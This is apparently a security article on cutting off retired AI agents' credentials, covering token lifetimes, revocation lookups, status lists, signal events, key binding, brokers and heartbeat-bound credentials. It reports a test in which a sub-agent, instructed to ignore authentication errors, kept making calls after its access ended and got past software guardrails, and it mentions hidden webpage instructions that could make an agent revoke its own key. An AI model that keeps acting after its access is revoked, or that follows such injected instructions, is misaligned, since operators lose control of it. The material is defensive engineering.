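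Subramanian and Sengupta propose tokens that contain quotas and spending budgets as well as an expiry date. In their example, a user gives a travel-planning agent a budget of $5,000, and that agent lets a flight-booking agent spend $1,500 of it. A spending limit suits purchases better than a limit on the number of calls, because one call could cost $20 or $5,000. But if two airlines each checked only the token, both could accept a $1,500 booking, so they would need some way to share the running total.

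Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use access tokens for high-risk applications. These suit a one-time action such as a bank transfer, but the agent can't safely retry if the reply gets lost. A single-use token also needs an expiry time, because an unused one would otherwise stay valid.

Single-use refresh tokens are easier to manage because only the issuer has to keep track of them. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance for research organisations that share login systems, describes how each renewal returns a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If a thief uses a copied token first, the agent's next renewal fails. The issuer has then received the same token twice and should revoke the whole chain of tokens.

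This alarm depends on the agent trying to renew again. A retired agent never does, so a thief who uses its last refresh token would not trigger it. The method is useful while an agent is in use, but the team still has to revoke the refresh token when it retires the agent.

### How web certificates became shorter

Browser makers faced a similar choice with the certificates that prove a website's identity. A browser could query the issuer to check whether a certificate had been revoked, but browsers commonly accepted the certificate if they got no response. An attacker who could block the check could therefore keep using a revoked certificate.

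Partly for this reason, the industry shortened the certificates' lifetimes. The maximum fell from 825 days in 2018 to 398 in 2020 and 200 in March 2026, and the rules will lower it to 47 days in March 2029. Issuers no longer have to provide revocation information for certificates that last a week or less.

Shortening the lifetimes of website certificates took years because many website owners still renewed them by hand. Agent developers also depend on automatic renewal, but their tokens can expire much sooner because the issuer doesn't have to verify who controls a website each time. The precedent supports using expiry as a backstop for unreliable revocation, but it doesn't establish whether an agent's token should last five minutes or an hour.

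### Lifetimes for the next support agent

A team replacing the support agent could start with these lifetimes and adjust them according to how often renewals fail. The lifetimes are a judgement based on the agent's work, not an official standard.

| Credential | Old lifetime | New lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token for customer records | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | The service never checks for revocation |
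| Sub-agent's token | 60 minutes | 5 minutes, with no renewal | Its tasks are short |
| Cloud session | 12 hours | 1 hour | A deny policy can end it sooner |
| Refresh token | No fixed end | 30 days, however often the agent uses it | A person confirms each month that the agent is still needed |
| API key | No expiry | 90 days, if the service allows it | The team can replace it on a schedule |
| Keys for testing | No expiry | 7 days | People forget them |

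If the outside service can't set an expiry date on the API key, the team can record a deletion date in the credential list and assign someone to delete the key by then. This is weaker than real expiry because it depends on that person.

With the shorter access tokens, closing the renewal path at 10:03 would end the agent's access to customer records by 10:18, even if nobody at the customer-records service blocked it. The API key could still work for up to 90 days, so the administrator would have to cancel it as promptly as before.

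## Issuing credentials that can be cut off quickly

Shorter token lifetimes reduce how long a retired agent keeps its access, but they don't end it immediately. Unless a service hears from the issuer that a token is no longer valid, it will keep accepting the token until it expires. Legant's documentation describes "instant offline revocation" as physically impossible without a round trip at every call.

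Revoking credentials quickly adds a burden somewhere in the system, and designers can only choose where it falls. The service can check with the issuer at every call, or the issuer can send out revocation notices. The service can also require frequent proof that the agent still has permission. Alternatively, an organisation can leave the service unchanged and remove the agent's ability to present the credential.

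### Looking up every call

If a service checks every token with the issuer, a revocation takes effect on the first call after the issuer records it. In Legant's strictest setting, the service also refuses any token whose ID is missing from the issuer's database.

Caching lengthens the time a credential keeps working after it is revoked. Okta's help page *Manage API keys* warns that a revoked key may keep working until the token issuer's cache expires, typically within five minutes.

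OpenSearch's *Revoke an API Key API* describes a stricter design. When an administrator revokes a key, the search database notifies every server in the cluster before it returns a success message. Teams that build their own services can copy this approach, though the command takes longer on a large cluster.

The main drawback is the traffic to the issuer. If 10,000 agents each make two calls a second, the issuer has to handle 20,000 lookups a second. With 60-minute tokens, the same agents would need only 3.5 renewals a second. If each agent calls only one service, caching every answer for ten seconds cuts the load to about 1,000 lookups a second, but a revoked token may then keep working for up to ten seconds longer.

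The delay a lookup adds to each call matters less for agents than for most programs. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) measured waits of 1.3 to 8.9 seconds for each reply from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. A lookup that takes a few milliseconds would hardly slow such an agent down.

A lookup covers only the tokens in that issuer's records. It would have stopped the support agent's access to customer records at 10:00, but not the cloud session, which came from a different issuer.

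### Publishing a list of token statuses

A service can avoid most of this traffic by downloading the status of many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a standard format for listing these statuses. The IETF has approved the draft and is preparing it for publication.

When the issuer mints a token, it assigns the token a position in a long row of bits and writes that position into the token, along with the list's web address. To revoke the token, the issuer changes its bit from 0 to 1. Here is a very short made-up list:

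```
position:  0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
status:    0  0  0  0  0  1  0  0
```

If the support agent's token has position 5 and the list marks that position as revoked, a service with the list refuses the token. The issuer signs the list, so a service can download it from any server and still detect changes. The issuer also compresses the list. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. An issuer can use two or more bits per token to add a "suspended" status.

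How long a revoked token keeps working depends on how often the list changes and how often the service downloads it. If the issuer publishes a new list every minute and the service downloads it every five minutes, a revoked token can work for about six minutes. The list is therefore little use for a five-minute token, which would usually expire first. The list would also need many positions, because 10,000 agents with five-minute tokens use about 3.6 million tokens a day.

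Looker and colleagues also value the list for privacy, because the issuer doesn't see which token a service is checking. A company that runs its own agents may instead prefer per-call lookup, because the issuer's log then shows every attempt to use a retired agent's token.

An attacker could hide a revocation by giving a service an older list of revoked tokens, which still has a valid signature. Legant's list has a version number that only increases, and a service keeps its current list if it receives one with a lower number.

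### Sending revocation events

The issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions and credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September.

The service first subscribes to the issuer's events. When an administrator ends the support agent's access, the issuer signs an event and either sends it to the service or holds it for the service to collect. Simplified, the event might look like this:

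```
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "example-login",
    "sub": "support-agent"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "admin",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Agent retired" },
      "event_timestamp": "10:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The event identifies the agent but not its tokens, so the service has to find the agent's sessions and end them. If the service accepts self-contained tokens, it must also keep a rule to refuse any issued to the agent before 10:00 until the last of them has expired.

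When everything works, the window lasts the few seconds it takes to deliver and process the event. If an event gets lost, the window lasts until the token expires. A receiver can also acknowledge an event that never reaches the gateways behind it, as happened in the 16-machine experiment.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) specifies what two products must support to work together, including a way for a service to request a test event from the issuer. A team can schedule these requests and raise an alarm when no event arrives, so that it discovers a broken connection before it has to retire an agent.

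Software can comply with the profile and still be unsuitable for retiring an agent. It has to support only one of three uses: ending sessions, reporting changed credentials, or reporting that a device no longer meets security rules. A product that handles only the device reports couldn't help to retire an agent. Senders also need to support only one way of identifying the subject of an event, which may be an email address. Many agents don't have one, and an agent that works through a manager's account has the manager's, so an event about that address could end the manager's sessions too.

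The profile isn't final. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review. The two underlying standards are further along. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* reports that eight production-ready products worked together in a test. Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals* names Google, IBM and Okta among the companies that have demonstrated the standards. An organisation using one of these companies as its identity provider still has to check whether the services its agents call will accept the events.

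### Tying tokens to a private key

A key-bound token works only for a caller that can prove it has a particular private key. OAuth has two common ways to do this:

- **DPoP**, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The agent creates a key pair, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each call, the agent signs a short message containing the address, the type of request and the time. The service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint.
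- **Mutual TLS.** The agent proves that it has the private key when it opens an encrypted connection, by presenting a certificate. The issuer has put the certificate's fingerprint in the token, and the service compares the two.

Both make a copied token useless without the key. The support agent's access token could sit in a log for its full 60 minutes, and someone who read the log still couldn't use it to access customer records. The protection is weaker if the key is an ordinary file on the same machine, because a thief can copy the key along with the token.

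Key binding doesn't shorten the revocation window for the agent itself. If the retired agent is still running and has its key, it can sign a valid proof for every call until its token expires.

However, the team can destroy the key, which makes every token tied to it unusable, even at services that never check for revocation. If the support agent's 09:50 token had been key-bound and the team had destroyed the only copy of the key at 10:00, the agent would have lost access to customer records 50 minutes early. Malicious software could get around this by signing DPoP messages with later times on them before the key is destroyed. A service can prevent this by requiring each message to include a random value that the service has just supplied.

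Ganesan proposes a way to ensure that only one copy of each key exists. A separate program on the agent's machine, called the Agent Authenticator, creates a different key for each agent and service inside a security chip that won't export it. The agent asks this program for signatures and never has the key. The program also subscribes to Shared Signals, so it destroys an agent's keys when the identity provider reports a revocation. The team can destroy one agent's keys without affecting other agents.

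Nobody has built the full design yet. On an ordinary computer, malicious code can't copy the key, but it can request signatures. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it launched, but Ganesan acknowledges that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat this software check. The machine also has to receive the revocation event. If it is offline, the key remains usable until somebody reconnects the machine or the agent's permission expires.

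The bigger obstacle is that the service must support key-bound tokens. Ganesan cites the security company Astrix's analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### Keeping the secret in a broker

When an outside service accepts only a fixed key, the organisation can't make it look tokens up or check signatures. It can keep the key away from the agent. Dodds (2026), in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place*, describes how a broker called Kody does this:

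1. The agent connects to the broker with its own authorisation and asks it to call a service.
2. The broker checks that this agent may use the service.
3. The broker adds the API key to the request as the request leaves its network.
4. The service accepts the key, and the broker passes the reply back to the agent.

An administrator cuts the agent off by revoking its connection to the broker. The agent never had the key, so nobody needs to replace it at the service, and other agents can keep using it through their own connections. This would have solved the support agent's worst problem, because the reporting script could have kept the shared key while the agent lost access on its next request.

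This speed is useful because replacing a key is often slow. Lane (2026), in *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age*, notes that at most providers a person still has to log into a dashboard, generate a new key and copy it to wherever programs need it. With a broker, the team can replace the key in one place and at a convenient time.

The cut-off works only if the broker has the only copy of the key, so Dodds adds that the team must have deleted the old copies when it moved the key into the broker.

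A broker can also give away a secret in a reply. Suppose the agent asks a cloud provider, through the broker, to create a new access key. The provider returns the key, the broker passes it on, and the agent now has a credential that works without the broker. To prevent this, the team can use an upstream key with a narrow scope, or have the broker block calls that create credentials.

Dodds explains that Kody runs scheduled jobs under the name of the person who turned them on and checks that person's access, which helps when the person leaves the company. But if only the agent is retired, a job its owner turned on would probably keep running until somebody canceled it.

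If a broker stops working, so does every agent that depends on it, and an intruder who controls the broker can use all the keys it holds. Dodds promotes Kody in the post and says less about these risks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Byoky*, covers an open-source wallet that also lets AI applications use keys without seeing them, and cautions that the claim that it works without servers needs a closer look. Before adopting any broker, a team should find out which machines its keys pass through.

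### How heartbeat-bound credentials work

Sub-agents make quick revocation harder because their tokens and their parent's tokens can be spread across many services. Deochake calls a sub-agent that keeps working after its parent is shut down a "zombie". The proposed remedy, published in May 2026, is a credential that works only while the parent keeps sending heartbeats, which are short signed messages showing that it is still authorised to run.

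The design has three roles:

- **The parent** is the agent that creates sub-agents. It derives a separate private key for each one and issues a credential tied to its own heartbeat key. Every ten seconds, it signs a new heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period.
- **The child** is the sub-agent. When it calls a service, the service sends it a random value. The child signs this value together with the latest heartbeat and returns both.
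- **The verifier** is the service. It already has a copy of the parent's public heartbeat key. It uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent, then verifies the parent's signature, the link between the credential and that parent, and the child's signature.

None of these checks requires contacting the issuer. An administrator revokes the children by stopping the parent's heartbeats, and the last heartbeat soon becomes too old. In effect, heartbeats give the credential a very short lifetime that the parent keeps renewing.

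Deochake proves that the longest revocation window is

**freshness limit + heartbeat interval + clock error**

The freshness limit is the greatest age at which the service accepts a heartbeat. The recommended settings are a 10-second interval and a 30-second limit, which give a worst case of 40 seconds if the clocks agree.

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00, and an administrator stops the parent a moment later. The service counts age in whole ten-second periods and accepts heartbeats up to three periods old, so the child can use this one until 10:00:40. If the administrator instead stopped the parent at 10:00:09, just before the next heartbeat, the child would still lose access at 10:00:40, 31 seconds later. A service whose clock was five seconds slow would accept the heartbeat until 10:00:45.

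Deochake compares the 40 seconds with 3,600 seconds for a one-hour token and reports a 90-fold improvement. The comparison is fair for a service that never checks for revocation, such as the customer-records service. The improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold. While the network is working, there is no improvement over looking up every token, because the lookup stops the agent on its next call.

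Heartbeats have a clearer advantage when the service can't reach the issuer. Deochake states that OAuth lookups let calls through in that situation, but some systems, including Legant, can refuse them instead. Refusing calls also limits how long a retired agent keeps access, but it cuts off every other agent too. With heartbeats, agents can keep working if their parents are still sending heartbeats.

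### Tests with running agents

Deochake tested the design with agents that used GPT-4o-mini to read files, review code, query databases and run commands in an isolated environment. The tests used shorter settings than recommended, with a worst case of 20 seconds.

| Test | Result without heartbeats | Result with heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the parent of five workers | 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, with one-hour tokens | 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then none |
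| Order a worker to ignore authentication errors after its access ends | 20 successful calls, with only software guardrails | 10 attempts, all refused |
| Steal a child's key and its latest heartbeat, then stop the parent | Access for up to an hour, by calculation | Thief and child both refused after 13.2 seconds |
| Stop the root of a 49-agent hierarchy | Not tested | All 48 other agents refused within 16.0 seconds |

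In the first test, the workers made about four calls a second under both conditions. At that rate, they could make about 160 calls in the recommended design's 40-second worst case, and about 14,000 in an hour with ordinary tokens. Even 160 calls could do a lot of damage if they delete files or send messages.

The second test shows why the check should be outside the agent. The malicious instruction worked on the model both times, and the worker kept trying to make calls. Guardrails running alongside the model didn't block those calls, but the credential check did. A service that looked up an ordinary token and found it revoked would also have refused them, so this result doesn't favor heartbeats over other checks by the service.

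The 49-agent hierarchy had one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. The coordinators and workers lost access within 16.0 seconds, and the sub-workers within 15.4, so access didn't last longer at the lower levels. This is the most important result for a team whose agents create other agents. The service has to check more signatures for each extra level. Deochake's printed verification steps cover only one parent, so a team that implements them has to repeat the heartbeat check for every level above. Otherwise, if a coordinator kept running after the root stopped, its workers could keep their access.

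Adding the check increased the time for five sample tasks by only 0.71%, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Deochake reports a single result for each test and controlled all the machines and services. The results show that the design works as described, but they don't show how it would behave across several companies' services.

### Where heartbeats fall short

The most immediate limit is that every service has to add the heartbeat check. Deochake suggests giving the tokens a long expiry time, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats determine how long they work. This is risky during a gradual rollout, because a service without the check would treat the token as an ordinary signed one and accept it for the full 24 hours, which is much worse than accepting the one-hour token it replaced. A team should keep expiry times short until every service that accepts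 the tokens checks heartbeats.

Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing heartbeats after the real parent has stopped. The only remedy is to message every service to stop trusting that key, a step that heartbeats otherwise make unnecessary. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is kept in secure hardware.

Lost heartbeats can stop legitimate work. If the parent crashes or its network fails for more than about 40 seconds, all its children lose access, even though nobody revoked anything. Occasional losses have much less effect. In a simulation in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, because a child could use a heartbeat up to 30 seconds old.

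A parent can also hand out a few heartbeats in advance to cover short interruptions. With three in reserve, wrongful refusals in the simulation fell to 0.01%. But a child could keep using the reserve after the parent stopped, which would extend the worst case from 40 to 70 seconds.

Retiring one child is also harder than retiring the whole group. Deochake's method is to stop sending heartbeats to that child, but all of a parent's children use the same heartbeat, and it isn't secret because they show it to every service they call. If a sibling passed on a copy, the retired child could keep working. Creating a separate parent key for an agent that the team may need to retire separately, or having the services block that agent by name, is safer.

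The 40 seconds start when somebody stops the parent. If the parent began to misbehave at 09:00 and nobody noticed until 10:00, the children could keep acting for an hour and 40 seconds. Heartbeats don't detect a bad agent or prevent an authorised one from doing harm.

### The Open Revocable Key Standard

These designs assume that the organisation knows the credential exists. A stranger who finds one of its API keys on a public website usually can't cancel it and may not know which company issued it. *Keys on Doormats* (Durumeric, 2026) found 1,748 exposed credentials in an analysis of 10 million websites, and many had been there for months or years. Of the keys exposed in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the compiled files that browsers download, so a developer searching the original code would have missed them.

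On September 9, 2026, Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposed the Open Revocable Key Standard, or ORKS. Its aim is that every leaked credential should be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". OffSeq's *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), a summary on a security news site, explains how it would work:

1. The issuer includes its own identity in the text of each key, so anyone who finds the key can tell where it came from.
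2. The issuer publishes the address for revocation requests in a standard place on its website.
3. The finder sends the key to that address. Having the key is enough, so the finder doesn't need an account or the owner's permission.
4. The issuer cancels the key, or restricts it and warns the owner before cancelling it.

An issuer can also attach limits to a key, such as an expiry date or a list of permitted network addresses.

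This would also help with offboarding, because a script could take each of a retired agent's keys from the secret store and send it to the right issuer, so nobody would have to visit several dashboards. It would also help an administrator who finds a stray key in a log and doesn't have the agent's client details.

The sixty seconds start when somebody finds the key, which may be months after the leak. Issuers would also have to make cancellation take effect quickly, because a new way to request deletion wouldn't shorten the delay Leon measured for Google's standard keys.

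The obvious danger is that anyone who obtains a working key could use the standard to revoke it maliciously, cutting off the programs that depend on it. In many cases this is still an improvement, because someone with the key could already steal data or run up charges, and an outage may do less harm. The argument is weaker for a key with a narrow scope that supports something important. A thief could otherwise do little with a key that only reads hospital equipment alerts, but revoking it could stop the hospital from receiving them. Hidden instructions on a webpage might also cause an agent to revoke its own key.

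ORKS includes an optional quarantine for this reason. The issuer temporarily restricts the key and notifies the owner, who can respond before the issuer cancels it. This reduces the harm from a false report but may leave a thief with some access in the meantime. An issuer could immediately cancel keys that can move money and quarantine those that keep a critical service running.

In September, OffSeq described ORKS as a draft open for comments, not yet a deployed standard. Its value depends on whether issuers adopt it and whether companies that scan for leaked keys use it.

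At least one existing product has a similar feature. Ory's *Self-revocation* describes a key-management system in which anyone who has an API key can revoke it without an administrator login, because the system accepts the key itself as proof. The feature doesn't work for self-contained tokens derived from the key.

### Matching designs to cases

A team can combine these designs, choosing mostly by who controls each service. For the next support agent, the customer-records team could look up every token, while a broker holds the outside service's API key. The sub-agent could have its own short-lived token, with heartbeats only if the order-history team agrees to check them.

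| Case | Suitable design | Time to cut the agent off | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own services, for risky actions | Lookup on every call, with key-bound tokens if the agent's machine can protect the key | The next call, plus any cache time | An issuer outage stops all agents |
| Own services with heavy traffic | Status list or pushed events, with short-lived tokens | Seconds to minutes | After a missed update, the token works until it expires |
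| Outside services that accept only static keys | Broker, with a narrow upstream key | The next request through the broker | The key stays valid, so any copy outside the broker still works |
| Agents that create sub-agents, at services the team controls | Heartbeat-bound credentials, or a separate token for each sub-agent with a lookup on every call | 40 seconds with heartbeats, or the next call with lookups | A stolen parent key defeats heartbeats; lookups need a record of every sub-agent's token |
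| Agents that create sub-agents, at outside services | A separate broker connection for each sub-agent | The next request after the team closes that connection | The team must close every sub-agent's connection |
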